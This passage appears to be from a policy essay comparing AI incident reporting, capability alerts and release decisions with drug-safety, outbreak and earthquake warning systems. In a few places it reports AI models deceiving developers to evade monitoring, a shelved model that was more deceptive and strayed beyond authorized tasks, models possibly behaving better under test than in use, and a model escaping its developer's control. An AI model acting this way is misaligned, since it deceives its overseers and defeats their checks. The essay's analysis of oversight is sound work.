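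The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, exposed a weakness in this approach. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a single case gives little reason to suspect the drug. Detecting the increased risk required comparing groups of patients, and Merck ran the trials that did this.

In a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients, 20 of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial's paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported only 17 of the 20. Its authors later said that the other three happened after a cutoff date set in advance, but the journal's editors said in 2005 that at least two of the authors knew about those three heart attacks well before publication.

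Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. To account for a fivefold difference on its own, naproxen would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third. There were few heart attacks, so the 95 percent interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.7 to 15. But even at the bottom of that range, naproxen would have to prevent about 40 percent.

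Merck also tested rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. In 2008, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from lawsuits against the company to reconstruct what it had known. In April 2001, an internal analysis of two of these trials had found 34 deaths among patients taking rofecoxib and 12 among those taking a placebo. That July, Merck sent the FDA figures based on a different method of counting deaths, which gave 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. Merck rejected criticism of how it had handled the data.

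Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with the drug as with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA shares responsibility for the delay, because it had the full count of heart attacks from an earlier trial against naproxen by early 2001, and the label didn't change until April 2002. But a duty to report results is weak when the company also chooses the method that produces them. A regulator with the records of individual patients can compare the company's method with another itself.

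An AI developer has even more control over the evidence than a drug company does, because it builds the model, runs the tests and interprets the scores. Scores can be misleadingly low if evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Outsiders therefore need to see the transcripts and know how hard the evaluators tried, just as the FDA needed to know how Merck had counted deaths.

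### What counts as an AI incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also runs California's earthquake warning program. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

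The law defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

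New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amendments brought its definitions close to California's. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader and included thefts of model weights that increased the risk of severe harm, even if no one had yet been hurt.

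The European Union's reporting limits depend on the type of harm. They are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within these limits:

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
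| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, a company must report a serious theft of model weights even if no one has used them to cause injury. This is sensible because the thief can use the weights immediately, and the authorities may need time to prepare.

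The fines in the state laws are small compared with what a report could cost the developer. In the earlier invented example, admitting a danger leads to a delay costing $100 million. A $1 million fine would equal only 1 percent of that, even if the developer were certain to be caught. Lawsuits may be a stronger incentive to report. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims over rofecoxib.

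### A dangerous ability and no incident

None of these incident rules requires a developer to report that a model has come close to a capability threshold. OpenAI published its finding about Astra's cyber abilities one day after making it, but the finding wasn't an incident under California's definition. Other parts of the laws come closer to requiring early warning but leave large gaps.

California requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

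In the EU, signatories of the code must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, including evaluation results, before putting the model on the European market. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. These requirements provide early warning, but the report is tied to the model's release, so it may arrive after months of internal use. The AI Act itself has a faster trigger, requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute. Compute is easy to predict and measure, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

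A developer may eventually have to report a dangerous ability, but no rule in California, New York or the EU sets a fixed deadline for doing so after a test crosses an alert threshold. Annex 2 is stricter, since a government may have to notify WHO of an event within 24 hours even if it has not yet made anyone ill.

The faster a hazard grows, the more a reporting deadline matters. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows by about a quarter in 24 hours and 32-fold in 15 days. If 5,000 new patients start a drug each month, about 2,500 more will start it in 15 days, and a reaction that affects one in 10,000 would most likely not occur among them.

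AI capabilities fall between these cases. In the earlier example, eight months of delays put the alert threshold at 21 percent of the capability threshold. If outside defenders can start preparing only when they receive a report, a 15-day reporting limit lowers the alert threshold to 19 percent, and waiting three months for the next summary lowers it to 12 percent. For capability findings, having a short deadline therefore matters much more than whether it is 72 hours or 15 days.

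### A clearinghouse and a complaints desk

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI abilities before any incident. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public. "Finders," who could be developers, outside evaluators or independent researchers, would send evidence to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders," such as health agencies, cybersecurity agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

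In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the finding, and over the next year the government and the developer use the model to find and fix flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model, its attacks have little effect. The scenario is optimistic because it gives the defenders a year. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the plan works only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't access a model that has it.

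The proposal is based partly on interviews with 66 experts and lists several reasons why finders keep quiet. Companies fear leaks of trade secrets. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information might be breaking the law, and many employees and contractors have signed confidentiality agreements. The proposal therefore combines mandatory reporting with legal protection for people who report. The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. That is cheap compared with a delayed release, though it excludes defenders' spending.

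O'Brien and colleagues worry that if a reportable ability is defined vaguely, companies would either report everything to avoid liability or withhold reports that might not qualify for legal protection. Experience with Annex 2 suggests that withholding is more likely. The proposal also relied partly on a duty to report test results to the US government under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

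*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to drug-safety reporting. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users and other companies could voluntarily report lesser ones. Reports would go through existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for a faulty medical AI system. The paper reviews 11 US reporting systems and recommends starting with a narrow list, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones.

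They also want safe harbors, which protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and haven't been willfully negligent. Their model is NASA's aviation reporting system, which gives pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. A safe harbor lowers *c* without requiring larger fines, but it suits honest mistakes better than commercial risks, since protection from a regulator doesn't stop customers from leaving when they read about the danger.

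Gailmard and colleagues argue that companies have less discretion over a report triggered by an actual event than over their own periodic risk assessments. That is an advantage, but a system that relies on events can't warn of a dangerous ability that nobody has used. Like Abraham and colleagues, they note that counts of events mean little without data on use. The two proposals would work well together, because a clearinghouse covers the time before an incident and event reports can reveal dangers that the tests missed.

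### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have let outsiders see some of the evidence. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

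Embedded evaluators can catch problems that would not appear in a written report, such as a test that ended too early or a change in how staff count successes. They also raise *q*, because a company is less likely to keep a bad result secret when outsiders work in the building.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, the government staff who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners have legal powers and report to an agency that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is a nonprofit that has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to have embedded evaluators.

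Even narrow redactions can remove a lot from a report, as they did with METR's on the pace of Anthropic's AI research, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Some secrecy is justified because details of how to speed up AI research or build a weapon can do harm. A government office with security-cleared staff could receive the unredacted reports, much as WHO receives notifications that it doesn't share with other countries.

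### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also report what a company would rather not. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

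The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher can break them while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Other employees have to decide what to tell an evaluator without knowing these things, and some will probably say less.

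California's law protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to address it. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. OpenAI announced its agreement to embed METR about a month after the dismissals. The agreement gives OpenAI's staff an approved outside group to talk to, but protection for those conversations still depends mainly on what the company has agreed to.

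## From signal to action

Getting a report to the right office sooner does not always bring action sooner. Drug withdrawals provide the longest record of this delay. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For a quarter of the drugs, the delay was 15 years or more.

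Drugs launched after 1960 had a shorter median delay of three years. First reports appeared sooner for more recently launched drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Drugs whose first report came quickly didn't leave the market any faster afterwards. In the earlier example, where 5,000 patients a month start a drug that harms one in 10,000, a three-year delay exposes another 180,000 people to the drug, which harms about 18 of them.

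Some of this delay was reasonable, because a first report is often a single case that proves little. The data may also understate the benefit of early reports. A drug launched in 2003 could appear in the study only if its two delays totaled ten years or less. If the first report took eight years, the withdrawal had to follow within two, but if the report took one year, the withdrawal could take another nine. This makes slow reports appear to lead to quick withdrawals. The study is strong evidence that regulators act slowly, but weaker evidence that faster reports make no difference.

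Regulators can also change a drug's label, which is much less drastic than withdrawing the drug. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers 172 signals that the European regulator's safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the label in response to 101 of them and closed the other 71 without action.

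Disproportionate reporting, meaning an unusually high number of reports, did not make a label change more likely. Of the 71 signals with disproportionate reporting, 56 percent led to a label change, compared with 59 percent of all signals. Variety of evidence mattered more, and the committee changed the label in 18 of the 20 cases where at least three kinds of evidence supported the signal, such as case reports, clinical trials and animal studies. A plausible mechanism also helped. The committee doubted that two arthritis drugs caused brain tumors, partly because their molecules are probably too large to enter the brain.

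The study left out 94 signals that the committee sent on to other procedures, and some of the most serious signals may have been among them. It still suggests that an AI developer who wants a quicker decision may gain more from adding a second kind of evidence than from running the same test more often.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

Health agencies have started to time each step of their response to an outbreak. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, they have seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the responsible authority, and another seven days to complete the early response. The early response has seven parts, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting treatment.

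*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 11 met all three parts. Officials took at least one response action within a day in 33 of the events, but they needed a median of eight days to finish responding.

Officials completed the response on time in 9 of 11 outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, but in only 1 of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles. The countries chose which events to include, so these rates may not be typical.

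Two later studies covered more events:

| | Events | Detected on time | Notified on time | Response completed on time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 134 | 72% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

In Liberia, staff recorded at least one obstacle to the response in 82 percent of events, compared with 57 percent for detection and 15 percent for notification (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*). About two-thirds of the obstacles to the response were a lack of money or problems with transport and supplies, such as broken motorbikes and fuel shortages. None was a delayed approval. Officials had usually made the decision but lacked the means to carry it out. Staff also recorded obstacles in events that met the targets, so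 these counts show where the work was difficult but not how many days of delay each obstacle caused.

Response isn't the weakest step in every system. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) found that Thai officials met the seven-day response target more often than the one-day notification target. For the most dangerous diseases, which Thai law requires officials to investigate within 12 hours, the response was on time in 99 percent of events. Thailand has response teams at every level from the national government down to the subdistrict, so it doesn't have to assemble one after the alarm.

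### Trains that stop without asking

An earthquake leaves no time to deliberate, so train and pipeline operators decide in advance what to do and let a computer do it. When seismometers along Japan's bullet-train lines detect a strong earthquake, they cut the power and the trains brake. No bullet train carrying passengers derailed in the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. One derailed in March 2022, during an emergency stop in a magnitude 7.4 earthquake, but nobody on board died. In the United States, some water utilities use ShakeAlert to close valves automatically, so that broken pipes can't drain their reservoirs.

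Automatic action works well in earthquake warning because a few seconds matter and a mistake is easy to undo. A utility that shuts a valve after a false alarm can reopen it within minutes. The closest AI counterpart is a filter that blocks a dangerous request as soon as a user sends it. An evaluation may take weeks, so acting on its result automatically would save little time.

Automation can also settle what happens after an alert if nobody decides. A slow decision costs the company sales if the release stops until someone approves it, but puts the public at risk if the release goes ahead until someone objects.

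### A week on alert in Japan

Japan has an agreed plan for the days after a large offshore earthquake, when a still larger one is more likely than usual. If an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 strikes around the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off the southwestern coast, experts check the data and the Japan Meteorological Agency issues an advisory. For a week, people are supposed to carry on as normal but check their supplies and be ready to evacuate.

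The agency issued its first such advisory on August 8, 2024, less than three hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki. In worldwide records, six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, or one in 240, were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or larger. Some trains ran more slowly, some towns closed their beaches, and the prime minister canceled a trip abroad. No larger earthquake followed, and the advisory ended after a week.

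In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, the agency first used a similar plan for the northern coast. It put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week at about one in 100. No earthquake of that size occurred that week either.

Under the cost rule, a one-in-240 chance justifies an action only if it would prevent damage worth at least 240 times its cost. Checking a flashlight and learning the way to higher ground easily meet that standard, but closing a beach in the middle of the summer holidays may not. The national plan left such choices to local governments and businesses, so some beaches closed and others stayed open.

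The plan includes a stronger response to a stronger warning sign. If part of the Nankai Trough breaks in an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, people elsewhere on the coast who couldn't escape a tsunami in time should leave home for a week.

An agreed threshold also makes it easier to decide against a warning. In January 2025, another earthquake off Miyazaki measured slightly below the threshold of magnitude 7, so the agency closed its inquiry the same night. Without it, officials would have had to defend that choice on its own merits, five months after issuing an advisory for the same area.

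### Leaving it to a committee

WHO's Director-General decides case by case whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after a committee of experts gives advice. This lets WHO consider things that a formula would miss, but it takes time and exposes the decision to political pressure.

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014, and declared an emergency on August 8, more than four months later. By then there were about 1,700 known or suspected cases and more than 900 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved. Better detection would not have removed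 this delay, because the officials had known about the outbreak for months.

The committee met about COVID-19 on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again on January 30 and recommended declaring one. In that week confirmed cases rose from about 580 to 7,800, though part of the increase came from more testing.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting of its emergency committee. The panel was at least as critical of what followed the declaration, when many governments waited to see how the virus would spread, and it called February 2020 a lost month. The declaration did not commit governments to any particular action.

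Some committee members had wanted an intermediate level of alert, because the rules allowed only a yes or a no. Governments have since added a level called a "pandemic emergency," but it is above the existing one. It applies only to an international emergency that has spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and seriously disrupted societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that requires a rapid international response. The new level may help prompt governments to act once an outbreak is clearly severe, but it would not have helped a committee that was unsure whether to declare an emergency at all.

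### Ten days without a vaccine

Officials can also take a quick, temporary measure while they gather evidence for a longer-lasting one. On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six women who received it developed rare, dangerous blood clots. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so the known rate was less than one in a million.

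Pausing did relatively little harm because two other vaccines were widely available and Johnson & Johnson's accounted for less than 5 percent of US shots. It also had the immediate benefit of alerting doctors that heparin, the blood thinner usually used to treat clots, could make this condition worse.

The agencies lifted the pause after ten days. By then they knew of 15 cases, all in women and most in women under 50, among about eight million vaccinated people. They could now give the vaccine a specific warning, which would have been hard to write on the first day.

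The pause made Americans less confident that the vaccine was safe. In YouGov's polls, the share who considered it safe fell from 52 percent just before the pause to 37 percent just after, while opinions of the other two vaccines changed little. Vaccinations of all kinds began to fall in the United States around the same time, but many of the most willing people had already had their shots, so the pause may not have been the cause.

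Officials couldn't undo the pause's effect on confidence by lifting it. The loss of confidence was partly justified, because the Johnson & Johnson vaccine carried a risk that the others didn't, and the FDA limited its use for that reason in May 2022. The loss would have been a much stronger argument against the pause if it had spread to the safer vaccines.

### What happens after an alert at Google

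Google's procedure after an alert combines rules agreed in advance with case-by-case judgment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess it and draw up a response plan. Google fixes some parts of this process in advance and leaves others open:

| Step | Fixed beforehand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Staff must assess the model's closeness to the critical level and its risk | How long this may take, and whether outside experts take part |
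| Safeguards | A recommended level of security against theft for each critical level | Which other safeguards to use, which Google may decide only when a model reaches the level |
| Review | For a model at a critical level, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Decision | An "appropriate governance function" must approve an outside release of a model at a critical level | Who sits on it |

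Some of this flexibility is sensible. Google can't choose the best defense against a new kind of attack until it understands the attack. But even before it knows anything about the attack, it could set a deadline for the assessment and name the people who will decide.

Google used to be more specific about who decides and what they might do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve a response plan. It also listed putting a model's release or further development "on hold" as an option if the available safeguards were not good enough. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, left that option out of its section on response plans, and the current version has not restored it.

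The missing sentence matters most for development. Google already requires internal approval before releasing a model at a critical level, so the model isn't released if nobody decides. For misuse dangers, Google doesn't require the same safeguards before further development. The framework gives staff no clear point at which to stop training unless the problem is poor security against theft.

An alert by itself does not block a release either. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 after the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards in place, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which summarizes Google's own account. Google had also reported crossing a cyber alert threshold with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. An alert that stays on for most of a year can be useful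 if staff spend the time building defenses. Google said in 2025 that it was speeding up that work, but outsiders can't tell how much it had finished before the next model arrived.

Google can still hold back a model when no written rule requires it. In September 2026 it said it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give only limited access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on trusted access through the Fairwind Program. Like the vaccine pause, limited access is easy to reverse, and it lets the company learn how people use the model before many more people get access.

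### A shelved model and a proposed wait

OpenAI went further the same month and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

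This is a good example of a company acting on a warning before the public could be harmed, even though doing so somewhat disadvantaged the company. But the warning was about the model's behavior, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders don't know how close the model was to that standard or whether earlier models had barely met it.

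OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If its engineers had found and fixed the cause of the bad behavior, the system worked as it should. But further training may instead have taught the model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Passing the same tests a few weeks later doesn't show which happened.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a law requiring a company that has a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He would also give the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture."

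If capabilities double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. The wait would not prevent all of that growth, because people and older models could continue the work. The wait would also be shorter than the five months the developer in the earlier example needed to assess an alert and prepare safeguards. A company with most of its safeguards already in place would benefit far more than one starting from nothing.

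Amodei's wait, like Japan's advisories, has a length set in advance. The chance of a larger earthquake falls as the days pass, so people can safely relax after a quiet week even if they have learned nothing new. But an AI model is just as dangerous on day 90 as on day one unless somebody has used the time to test it or build defenses. A rule that specifies only the number of days could become a formality, so it would be stronger if it also required the company to finish certain tests before the wait ended.

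### Emergency plans in China and the West

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the four phases of the country's emergency management: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the harm, and rebuilding and learning from what happened. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that use the same four phases.

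Zhang and colleagues argue that the safety frameworks of Western AI companies, with their thresholds, tests and planned safeguards, fit the first two phases. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI has a similar design. Its "yellow lines" work like alert thresholds, and crossing one of its "red lines" can lead to limits on a model's release or further development.

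The frameworks offer less for the last two phases, response and recovery. For response, Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to dangerous models and lining up outside experts in advance. If a model escaped its developer's control, the companies that rent out computing power could cut it off. For recovery, they recommend investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and regular exercises based on past incidents. Both are ordinary practices in other kinds of emergency work. An exercise could quickly reveal, for example, that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a model down.

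China and the West have different gaps. China requires providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so officials can already block a release. But the required tests mostly cover matters such as content, discrimination and reliability, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks and making developers adopt safety frameworks.

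California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, but they don't need an official's approval to release a model. Because each developer writes its own framework, the state can enforce only what the developer chose to include. If a developer promises to assess an alert but sets no deadline, it can take months to do so without violating its framework.

Voluntary promises are also easy to drop or ignore. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." Eight, including all three Chinese signatories, have not published one, according to Zhang and colleagues. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve a problem that involves all the companies.

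Chinese regulators have moved quickly against a narrower danger. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms over data security concerns. Like the vaccine pause, the restrictions were limited and reversible. They were also easier to impose than stopping a company from training a model, because the government was mostly telling its own institutions what software to use.

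### More flaws than anyone can fix

Software security shows what can happen when detection improves faster than the response. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Repairs have not always kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the list didn't show.

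Better detection can lengthen delays. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a set of programs and the maintainers can fix 600. After ten months, 4,000 flaws are waiting, and if the maintainers work through them in order, a new report waits almost seven months. If AI had found 2,000 flaws a month from the start, 14,000 would be waiting and a new report would wait almost two years.

Maintainers can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so a team that could identify those would have far fewer urgent repairs. But prediction is imperfect, and publishing a flaw before a fix exists can help attackers find it. Large companies can also increase their capacity to fix flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026. Volunteers who maintain free software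 in their spare time can't expand their work this way.

The same could happen inside an AI company. If better evaluations produce alerts for five dangers at once and one team builds all the safeguards, work on four of them will have to wait. Hiring more evaluators would then add to the list of known problems without making the next model safer.

### What a developer can and cannot take back

Unlike a seismologist, a developer can stop the hazard itself. It can end a training run, keep a model inside the company or, if the model runs on the company's servers, switch it off. Google did this on a small scale in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after the feature produced faulty pictures.

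Publishing a model's weights removes the last of these options. Anyone can copy the files and run them on their own computers, and users can often remove the safeguards with further training. The developer can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but it cannot recall the others. Drug withdrawals are often incomplete too. Onakpoya and colleagues found that only 9 percent of the 462 drugs they studied were withdrawn worldwide, and 39 percent were withdrawn in just one country. But pills run out or expire once production stops, whereas a copied model lasts as long as somebody keeps it.

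Whether a developer can switch a model off after release should affect how much evidence it needs before it delays the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would cause $10 million of damage a month, and that people would discover the danger after three months of use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then switch it off, which limits the damage to $30 million. If the developer has published the weights, the damage may continue for three years, until better defenses make the model harmless, and reach $360 million.

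Suppose a delay costs $15 million and would reveal the danger before release. The delay is worthwhile for the hosted model only if the chance of danger is above 50 percent, but for the published model the threshold is about 4 percent. An alert that would justify only extra monitoring for a hosted model could therefore be a good reason not to publish the weights.

Google's framework allows the company to release a model's weights but doesn't set a stricter test for doing so. Google may accept a lower level of security for a model at a critical level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Those benefits can be large, since outside researchers can study an open model in ways they can't study a hosted one. But Google has to decide with the evidence it has on the day of release, and can't undo the release when better evidence arrives.

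Stopping also does less good if rivals are about to release similar models. Drug withdrawals rarely have this problem, because competitors don't usually start selling the same drug. A pause can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay to fix their systems, or if rivals would have learned from the shelved model. A law like the one Amodei proposes would keep competitors in the same country from gaining an advantage by skipping the pause, but it would not bind developers elsewhere.

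## Checking warnings against what happened

Shelving a model or stopping a train is worthwhile only if the warning behind it was sound, so each field needs a way to check its warnings afterwards. Seismologists have the easiest job, because their instruments record the shaking whether or not anyone sent an alert. Drug-safety researchers and epidemiologists must assemble a record from slower sources. AI developers have not yet settled what such a record would contain.

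### Alerts and seismograms

*ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, which the USGS released in April 2026, reviews everything the system did during the magnitude 7.0 Cape Mendocino earthquake of December 2024. ShakeAlert runs three algorithms. EPIC uses the first waves to locate the earthquake at a single point. FinDer fits a line to the pattern of shaking, because a large earthquake ruptures a long stretch of fault. GFAST-PGD takes the location from the other two and estimates the magnitude from how far the ground has moved.

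EPIC's first estimate put the earthquake only 10 kilometers from its true location, partly by luck. One station had triggered early on a spurious signal, which happened to keep the location accurate and also helped the magnitude estimate. FinDer followed three seconds later with a location closer to the stations on land. It then produced two different rupture shapes, so the forecast of where people would feel shaking, and how strongly, fluctuated a little. GFAST-PGD didn't meet the threshold for contributing to an alert but otherwise worked as expected.

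The system delivered about five million phone alerts in California and Oregon. Seismograms showed that the longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking were between 5 and 55 seconds. The alert was correct if judged only by the outcome, but the review still lists faults, including poor offshore locations and the handling of spurious triggers. Spurious signals helped in 2024 but caused the false Carson City alert a year later.

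The recordings also remain useful for testing new software. *Performance of bEPIC Through the 2024 M 7.0 Mendocino Earthquake Sequence* (Williamson, Lux and Allen, 2025) compared another algorithm with EPIC on the same earthquakes. *The December 5, 2024 Offshore Cape Mendocino Earthquake* reports 1,808 answers to a questionnaire on early warning, which researchers can use to learn how the warning worked for people.

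### Reactions that are already known

A drug-safety signal can take years to resolve, so researchers test their methods on reference sets. These list pairs of drugs and possible reactions for which researchers have already judged whether the drug causes the reaction. A good method flags the real reactions but not the pairs thought to be unrelated.

In 2012, Patrick Ryan and colleagues at the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a US research project, tested eight methods for detecting drug reactions in ten databases of health records covering more than 130 million people. They used 53 pairs of a drug and a health problem, of which 9 were real reactions and 44 were not. At the usual level of statistical significance, every method flagged more than 18 percent of the harmless pairs, and fewer than 38 percent of any method's flags were correct. When the researchers limited false flags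 to 10 percent of the harmless pairs, the methods caught between 9 and 33 percent of the real reactions.

Even these figures probably make the methods look better than they are, because about one in six pairs in Ryan's set was a real reaction. If a method catches half of the real reactions and flags 20 percent of the harmless pairs, about a third of its flags on that set would be correct. If only one pair in 100 were real, about one flag in 40 would be correct.

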